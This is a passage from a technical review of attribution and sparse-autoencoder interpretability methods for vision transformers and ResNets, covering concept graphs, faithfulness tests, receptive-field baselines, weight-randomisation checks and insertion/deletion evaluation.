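Kim and colleagues took the layer-by-layer route in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, but only for the convolutional network ResNet-50. Their method, interlayer concept attribution, describes the vector at each position of a layer as a weighted sum of concept vectors. To measure how much an earlier concept contributes to a later one, it rebuilds the whole earlier layer from its concepts and runs the network from there to the later layer. With x̃ᵢ for the resulting vector at position i, v for the later concept's direction and tᵢ for its original strength at that position, the alignment score is

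S = Σᵢ tᵢ · cos(x̃ᵢ, v)

The method then attributes S to the earlier concept's strengths uₚ with integrated gradients, scaling the rebuilt layer X̂ from zero to its full value:

contribution = Σₚ uₚ · ∫₀¹ ∂S(αX̂)/∂uₚ dα

Summing over positions p gives one number for each pair of concepts. Repeating this for successive layers gives a graph. In one example, a concept for "red" in a low layer contributes to a "bird chest" concept in a higher layer, which supports the class "house finch".

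To choose the attribution method, Kim and colleagues removed earlier concepts in order of their scores and tracked the highest cosine similarity between any position and the later concept. They also ran the reverse test, starting with no concepts and adding them. On 100 ImageNet images, integrated gradients produced the steepest fall and the fastest rise in similarity, ahead of gradient × input, LRP and SHAP. This is good evidence for the ranking on ResNet-50, but it may not carry over to vision transformers, because AttnLRP outperformed integrated gradients when the group traced features in a vision transformer to pixels.

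The insertion curves sometimes rose above the level of the complete layer before all the concepts had been inserted. This can happen because cosine similarity depends on a vector's overall angle. If a later vector is (3, 4) and the target direction is (1, 0), the similarity is 0.6. Removing a concept that supplied the part (0, 4) raises it to 1, although the component along the target is still 3. A concept can therefore have a negative contribution because it adds unrelated content at the same position, even if it doesn't suppress the target. An SAE feature's activation before its threshold wouldn't have this problem, because it depends on the vector's component along one direction.

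Kim and colleagues chose k-means over SAEs for this analysis because the SAEs' relative reconstruction error was above 1 in most layers. The error of k-means, which groups similar vectors and uses the centre of each group as a concept, stayed between 0.37 and 0.69, although the SAEs were slightly better in the last two layers tested.

This comparison doesn't show that SAEs are unsuitable for tracing in general. An error above 1 suggests that these SAEs were badly fitted, since SAEs for vision transformers often reconstruct more than 90% of the variance. K-means also had an advantage, because a separate optimisation found the best concept strengths for each vector, whereas the SAEs had to use their encoders. Even so, the k-means error of 0.69 means that the concepts miss about 47% of the vector's squared length, and the graph omits any influence that passes through the missing part.

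### The residual replacement model

A different group, also led by authors named Kim, built a comparable graph for vision transformers. Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, used the SAEs from their study of 6,600 hand-labelled features, which cover every layer of a supervised vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2. Their model replaces the tokens at each layer with SAE features plus an error term for whatever the SAE misses. The importance of the link from an earlier feature u to a later feature d is

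I(u → d) = (∂m/∂d) · (∂d/∂u) · (u − u′)

Here m is the number to explain, such as a class score, and u′ is the earlier feature's median activation over the dataset. The procedure picks the most important features in the last layer, then picks the features in the previous layer with the strongest links to them, and repeats this step back to the first layer.

Subtracting the median helps with features that are active in almost every image. If the background feature in the DINOv3 example had a median activation of 300 and an activation of 340 in one photograph, subtracting the median would leave only 40, while Gu and colleagues' scores would use the full 340.

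Tracing a feature back to earlier features can separate properties that share a location. In the graph for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, features for green colour dominate layers 0 to 5, features for round shapes appear in layer 6, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9 combines the two. A pixel map for the layer 9 feature would presumably highlight the apple without separating its colour from its shape.

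The same procedure works for a single feature if m is that feature's activation. A layer 3 feature for the upper half of a curve traces back to a simpler curve feature in layer 2, a line feature in layer 1 and colour contrasts in layer 0. Another layer 3 feature fires on the left side of objects, and its graph contains several position features. The graph also contains the layer 2 error term, so the feature depends partly on information the SAE didn't capture.

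The main test of these graphs measures faithfulness, which is the share of the class score that survives when the network keeps only the selected features and all others take their median values:

faithfulness = (m(selected) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

These scores, averaged over graphs of different sizes, are the 82–94% mentioned earlier, with the supervised model highest and CLIP lowest. With single units of the network instead of SAE features, the scores were 61.4% for the supervised model, 42.8% for DINOv2 and 32.4% for CLIP. With SAE features but ordinary gradients, they were 74.2%, 64.1% and 52.2%, in the same order. Most of the difference between ordinary gradients and the full method comes from a correction for noisy gradients, which removes or rescales some paths in the backward pass. The correction extends a method from *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2025).

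High faithfulness shows that the selected features are enough to produce the prediction, but it is weaker evidence that the links between them are right. Kim and colleagues tested the links by removing the selected features in one layer and measuring how much the activation of the selected features in later layers fell. It fell by an average of about 54% in all three models, compared with 31–36% for randomly chosen features. The links are clearly better than chance, but almost half of the later activation doesn't depend on the earlier features in the graph.

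A practical test supports at least some of the links. The feature for "freight car" traced back to features for containers, wheels and graffiti, and graffiti is a known false cue for that class. For seven classes with known false cues, Kim and colleagues found the responsible feature in the graph of a single image and switched it off. The model became better at telling real members of the class from images with only the false cue. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect, and its overall accuracy barely changed (84.9% to 84.8%).

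To keep the graphs readable, the model averages each feature over all tokens. This makes computing the links about 200 times faster but removes all locations from the graph. The graph can show that "green" contributed to "Granny Smith", but not whether the green came from the apple or the grass. Locating the features would still require a separate attribution map for each one.

### Using sparse features to improve a class map

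Attribution can also run in the other direction, with SAE features helping to locate the evidence for a class prediction. Šula (2026), in *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, starts from TransMM, an existing method that resembles attention rollout but weights the attention by its gradient. The thesis adds what it calls Feature-Gradient Attribution. At selected layers, each patch token t gets the score

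sₜ = Σₖ (gₜ · wₖ) · f(t, k)

where gₜ is the gradient of the class score and f(t, k) is the activation of SAE feature k. After centring and rescaling the scores within the image to get ŝₜ, the method converts each into a factor

exp(log(c) · tanh(κ · ŝₜ))

that multiplies the attention to that token. A token with a typical score gets a factor of 1. If c = 10, the factors range from 0.1 to 10, and κ controls how quickly they reach those limits.

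The tests used chest X-rays, endoscopy images and ImageNet photographs. The first measure, SaCo, checks whether replacing patches with higher scores affects the prediction more. The second is the correlation between the total score of 20 random patches and the change in the class score from replacing them. The table also includes a control that randomly reassigns the SAE's decoder directions to different features.

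| Images | Measure | TransMM | With SAE features | With shuffled decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | SaCo | 0.459 | 0.507 | 0.434 |
| | Correlation | 0.309 | 0.442 | 0.319 |
| Endoscopy | SaCo | 0.504 | 0.656 | 0.567 |
| | Correlation | 0.479 | 0.525 | 0.480 |
| ImageNet | SaCo | 0.250 | 0.337 | 0.242 |
| | Correlation | 0.314 | 0.358 | 0.250 |

The method beats TransMM in every row, but it's doubtful that the sparse features are responsible. The sum over features can be rearranged as

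sₜ = gₜ · Σₖ f(t, k) · wₖ = gₜ · x̂ₜ

where x̂ₜ is the SAE's reconstruction of the token without its offset. The supplement to the workshop version, *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* (2026), gives this derivation. The individual features drop out, and what remains is gradient × input for the reconstructed token. Apart from the offset, using the original token xₜ would change the score only by the gradient times the reconstruction error.

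Shuffling the decoder destroys the reconstruction, which could explain the worse results that Šula takes as evidence that the features' meanings matter. In the toy SAE from the first section, the token (3, 0.4) has the reconstruction (2.5, 0). With a gradient of (1, 0), its score is 2.5, and gradient × input on the original token gives 3. Swapping the first two decoder directions changes the reconstruction to (0, 2.5) and the score to 0. The control therefore shows that the token's content matters, which would be true without an SAE.

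Gradient × input on the original tokens is a better control, and the workshop supplement defines it as a "direct baseline". On ImageNet, where the SAEs reconstruct about 99% of the variance, it should give similar maps unless the gradient points strongly along the small reconstruction error. The SAE would still help break a patch's score down into named features, which a single product of gradient and token can't do.

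## What a feature's attribution map should be compared with

Like Šula's method, CaFE needs to be compared with a baseline that doesn't depend on the individual feature. CaFE's maps restore a feature's activation faster than the activation ranking does, but a map of everything that influences the token where the feature fires might do the same.

### Three choices in every measure

Measuring a receptive field involves choosing a target inside the network, a way to trace influence on it, and a way to pool the results. In *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, Kumar and Jain (2026) chose the whole vector of a DINOv2 patch token as the target. They encoded the same pixels twice, once in the full image and once in a crop aligned with the patch grid, and measured how much the token's vector changed. They then grouped background tokens by their distance from the nearest object.

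On 900 images and four DINOv2 models, background 4 to 16 pixels from an object changed 32–67% more than background at least 64 pixels away, in the layer where the change was largest. This difference shrank or reversed in the final layer. The comparison with distant background is needed because cropping can change any token, so only the extra change near objects could be due to the objects. Even that extra change might have another cause, such as shadows next to the objects.

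The table lists the three choices for the main measures and what each study compared its results with.

| Measure | Target | Tracing | Pooling | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, ERF | Central unit | Gradient | Mean over images | Gaussian prediction |
| Raghu and colleagues, gradient maps | All channels of the central token | Gradient | Mean absolute value over channels and images | ResNets |
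| Kim and colleagues, averaged gradient | Channel average of the central token | Gradient | Positive part, mean over images | Untrained models, random position embeddings |
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues, attention distance | One attention head | Attention weights | Mean distance over queries and images | Other heads and layers |
| Abnar and Zuidema, rollout | One output token | Product of attention matrices | Mean over heads | Raw attention |
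| Zhang and colleagues, perturbation | One token's vector | Noise added to another token | Length of the change, mean over images | Other model sizes |
| Kumar and Jain, crop instability | One token's vector | Cropping | Change by distance from an object | Distant background |
| Han and colleagues, CaFE | One feature at one token | AttnLRP and three alternatives | One score per patch | Activation ranking |
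| Ro and colleagues, CDS | One feature's activation map | One-patch crop shift | Earth mover's distance, mean over five images | Other features |
| Gu and colleagues, sparse attribution | One class-token feature | Gradient times patch-feature activation | Sum of absolute values over patches | Dense gradient, random features |

Most of these comparisons are between models, layers or heads. They show how receptive fields differ, but not how much of a feature's map is specific to that feature.

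### From a token's receptive field to a feature's

For gradients, a short calculation links the two. Let z be a token with D entries and x_p the pixel values of patch p. The Jacobian block J_p is the matrix of derivatives ∂z/∂x_p, which has one row for each token entry and one column for each pixel value. While a sparse feature with encoder direction w is active, its activation is f = w · (z − c) + b. By the chain rule,

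∂f/∂x_p = wᵀJ_p

The token's ERF at patch p is the length of the whole block, ‖J_p‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The feature's gradient map at p is ‖wᵀJ_p‖. Each entry of wᵀJ_p is the inner product of w with one column of J_p, so it can't exceed the length of w times the length of that column. Squaring and adding over the columns gives

‖wᵀJ_p‖ ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖J_p‖

A patch that has no influence on the token therefore has no influence on any of its features. But a patch can strongly influence the token and have almost no influence on a particular feature, if the change it makes to the token is nearly orthogonal to w.

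Suppose a token has two entries and an image has two relevant patches, each reduced to a single pixel value. The Jacobian block is (1, 0) for the token's own patch and (0, 0.1) for the distant patch.

| | Own patch | Distant patch |
|---|---|---|
| Token's ERF | 1 | 0.1 |
| Feature with w = (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Feature with w = (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| Feature with w = (0, 1) | 0 | 0.1 |

The token's ERF is ten times stronger at its own patch than at the distant one, yet the last feature depends entirely on the distant patch. The feature's gradient there is small only because w has length one. With w = (0, 10), which an SAE encoder could easily learn, the gradient would be 1.

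Gradient maps of whole tokens peak at each token's own patch, while CaFE maps suggest that some features respond to content elsewhere. Both can be true of the same token, so a local token ERF isn't evidence that all the token's features are local.

### Which methods obey the bound

Gradient × input satisfies it with an extra factor, the length of the patch's pixel vector. Integrated gradients does not, because it also uses gradients from images other than the real one. Suppose a token entry equals min(1, x₁ + x₂), as in the earlier toy feature that either patch alone can activate. On the full image, the Jacobian is zero for both patches, but integrated gradients assigns each ½.

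AttnLRP can also violate the bound. Suppose changing a pixel makes a token longer or shorter without changing its direction. LayerNorm cancels the change in length, so the gradient is zero except for a tiny effect from LayerNorm's stabilising constant. AttnLRP treats the standard deviation as a fixed number, so it still passes relevance back to the pixel.

When occlusion changes the token from z to z′, a ReLU feature's activation changes by at most ‖w‖ · ‖z − z′‖, because ReLU never enlarges a difference. This bound doesn't hold for Top-K features, because a tiny change in the token can push a feature out of the top k and set its activation to zero.

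With integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, a patch's score for a weighted sum of token entries is the weighted sum of its scores for the individual entries. If a(p) is the vector of patch p's scores for the token entries and w is the vector of the feature's weights on those entries, the feature's score before the ReLU or Top-K step is w · a(p), which is at most ‖w‖ · ‖a(p)‖. The baseline for a feature's map should therefore come from the same attribution method as the map. Comparing an AttnLRP map with a gradient ERF would mix the effect of the feature with the difference between the methods.

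### The token's receptive field as a baseline

The token's ERF also describes what a typical direction in the token's space depends on. Averaged over random directions w of length one, the squared gradient map is

mean of ‖wᵀJ_p‖² = ‖J_p‖² / D

Up to a constant factor, then, the token's ERF is the map one would expect from a feature with a random encoder direction. Dividing the feature's map by this expectation gives

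r(p) = √D · ‖wᵀJ_p‖ / (‖w‖ · ‖J_p‖)

A ratio of 1 means the feature depends on the patch about as much as a random direction would. For a 768-dimensional token, the maximum is √768, or about 28. In the two-patch example, the feature with w = (0, 1) has a ratio of 0 at its own patch and 1.4 at the distant one, which is the maximum for two dimensions. The ratio becomes unreliable where ‖J_p‖ is close to zero, so it is best read alongside the original map.

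SAE features aren't random directions, though, so a fairer baseline may be the average map of other features that fire at the same token. *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 500 active features per patch for SAEs trained on CLIP-B/32. These features share the same Jacobian blocks and differ only in their encoder directions. KernelSHAP can compute all their maps with little extra processing, because each run on a partly hidden image gives the activations of every feature.

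This baseline could change how one interprets CaFE's main examples. The map for "Despair" starts from a patch of floor and highlights spilled pills. If most other features at that floor token also highlight the pills, the map shows what information the token has taken in from the image, and little that is specific to "Despair". The same applies to the maps for "three", which highlight objects that might stand out for any feature.

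Neither version of CaFE reports such a comparison in its main experiments. The 2026 framework of Kim and colleagues already includes receptive fields for whole vision transformer tokens, so they could add this baseline without a new attribution method. For each feature, they could run the insertion test with the feature's own ranking and again with the token's, then report the difference in area. This difference should be close to zero for most localised features. If it were also close to zero for non-localised ones, CaFE would be tracing tokens correctly but adding little about individual features.

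### The firing patch and random order

An even simpler baseline ranks patches by their distance from the firing token, starting with the token's own patch. It needs no attribution and has far fewer ties than the activation ranking. It would be especially useful for localised features, where CaFE's modest advantage may come only from inserting the rest of the object around the firing patch.

Random order is needed for a different reason. Insertion scores depend on the feature as well as the ranking. Suppose a feature switches fully on once four particular patches out of 256 are all present. In random order, the last of the four appears on average after about 80% of the patches, so the expected area under the curve is about 0.20. If any one of the four patches is enough, the first appears on average after about 20%, and the expected area is about 0.80. An area of 0.8 would therefore be excellent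 for the first feature but no better than chance for the second. Subtracting each feature's random-order area before averaging would correct for this.

However, random order is a biased baseline for some tests. Removing random patches leaves scattered holes, while following an attribution ranking often removes a connected region. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a model can base its prediction on the pattern of holes, so random removal sometimes changes the output more than orderly removal does. For compact attribution maps, removing random groups of adjacent patches would be a better baseline.

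### Randomised weights

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes two checks that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. Unlike the baselines so far, these checks change the network. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, and the second retrains the network on shuffled labels. An attribution map that hardly changes in either case can't explain what the network learned. Guided backpropagation produces sharp, convincing pictures, but it failed the first check.

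*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative. For example, pure noise that depended on the weights would pass the first check. It's also unclear how much a map should change when the weights are randomised. The usual procedure randomises layers from the output downwards, which leaves the lower layers intact, so even a correct map may keep some of its structure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites published criticism of this procedure and uses the check only as a complementary diagnostic.

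Two recent papers test attribution maps for vision transformers by randomising model weights. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised the attention weights of DeiT-Small block by block, and its maps lost their structure. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) instead re-initialises ten randomly chosen layers and scores the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. It also shuffles the image's pixels to check that the maps respond to the image. Both papers explain class predictions rather than sparse features.

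The weight randomisation check should be interpreted differently for receptive fields, because some of their structure comes from the architecture. Residual connections carry each patch's content forward, so a token can depend mainly on its own patch even in an untrained transformer. A central peak that survives randomisation therefore isn't evidence that the method is faulty, but it can't show what the network learned either.

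The formula wᵀJ_p suggests two controls for a sparse feature. The first randomises only the encoder direction w, which keeps the trained network and, on average, gives the token's ERF. The second randomises the network, which changes J_p and shows which parts of the map come from the architecture. The original SAE may be meaningless on a random network's tokens, so the second control needs either the feature's score before its threshold or a newly trained SAE.

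In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) retrained SAEs on random versions of Pythia language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. A language model wrote a description of each feature and then used it to predict where the feature would fire. For the larger models, these predictions were about as accurate for features from random networks as for features from trained ones.

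However, the features from random networks mostly fired on one or a few specific words or word fragments, and they didn't become more abstract in later layers as features in trained models did. An equivalent difference in vision might be how far a feature's evidence extends beyond its own patch. If so, receptive fields could help distinguish learned features from random ones where descriptions can't, but that would require CaFE-style maps for SAEs trained on random vision transformers.

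Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. In their most successful baseline, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. These SAEs scored about as well as fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on targeted edits to the model's factual answers (0.73 against 0.72).

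That baseline is only partly random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction at right angles to that starting value. Two random directions in the main model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can align the features much more closely than chance would. With fully frozen random decoders, the editing score fell to about 0.56. The experiment shows that common metrics are poor at distinguishing good SAEs from restricted ones, but it doesn't show that random directions are as good as learned ones.

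Korznikov and colleagues also ran a small test on CLIP ViT-B/32, using SAEs that Joseph and colleagues had released. They compared images that activated trained features with images that activated features of SAEs with random weights. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 had clearer meanings, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous, and trained features weren't always clearly different from random ones.

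They judged the images by eye and didn't compute attribution maps, but the result suggests a useful control for CaFE. Reviewers could label a mixture of maps from trained and random features without knowing which was which. If they found names like "Despair" just as easily for the random features, then an easily found name would be weak evidence that a trained feature is meaningful.

### Blank images and missing patches

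The insertion test has a weakness that better baselines can't remove: its first images are almost entirely blank, and blank regions can distort a classifier's predictions. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and classified the results with a ResNet-50. The predictions drifted towards classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, evidently because the pattern of black squares resembles them. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions were largely unrelated to its content.

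This bias can make an evaluation useless. When Jain and colleagues removed the patches that LIME ranked highest, the ResNet's predictions changed about as quickly as they did when patches were removed in random order, so the test couldn't show whether LIME's rankings were good.

Attention works with any number of tokens, so in a vision transformer one can instead drop a patch's token after adding the position embeddings and run the network on the rest. With this method, the predictions of a small vision transformer, ViT-S, remained sensible even with large parts of the image missing, and LIME's rankings clearly beat random ones. Retraining the model with half the patches missing made little difference, which suggests that the original model already handled missing tokens well. Blacking out patches also did much less harm in ViT-S than in the ResNet, although dropping tokens was better still.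 CaFE's blank images may therefore distort its results less than the ResNet experiments suggest.

Two differences limit how far these findings apply to sparse features. The experiments measured the predictions of supervised classifiers, and a feature in a middle layer of CLIP may be more sensitive than a final prediction. Insertion tests also begin with far fewer than half the patches. A sequence with only the class token and one patch is hardly more natural than a blank image, because a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.005 in the full image.

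Blurring the missing parts avoids sharp black edges but leaves some information in them. Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the class of fully blurred images. For CaFE's feature that responds to green images, a blurred starting image would already be green, so any ranking could get a high score.

Dropping tokens also creates a problem specific to features of patch tokens, because the feature's activation can't be read if the firing token is dropped. The natural solution is to keep that token throughout and drop only the others. The same rule would make deletion tests more informative, because they would then measure which other patches the feature needs, which is what matters for non-localised features.

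### When insertion and deletion disagree

A ranking scores well on insertion if its first patches are enough to activate the feature, and well on deletion if removing its first patches quickly takes away something the feature needs. Different rankings can therefore do best on the two tests, even in a tiny example. Suppose an image has four patches and a feature fires only if patches 1 and 2 are both present. A larger area is better for insertion, and a smaller one is better for deletion.

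| Ranking | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2, 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The first ranking wins the deletion test because removing patch 1 switches the feature off at once. The second wins the insertion test because both necessary patches are present after three steps instead of four. An ideal ranking, which would start with patches 1 and 2, would win both tests, but real attribution maps are rarely ideal, so the choice of test can decide which method scores better.

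In published results on convolutional networks, the ranking of attribution methods can change with the test. For ResNet-50, Kim and colleagues report that the highest point of the map was on the right object in 75.9% of cases for integrated gradients and 65.4% for plain gradients. When they hid random pixels and correlated the drop in the class score with the pixels' attribution, plain gradients did better, scoring 0.063 against −0.016 for integrated gradients. But integrated gradients came first in both insertion and deletion when the same group traced concepts between layers of that network. AttnLRP's lead in CaFE's insertion test likewise comes from one kind of target and one test, and it may not hold for deletion with the firing patch kept in place.
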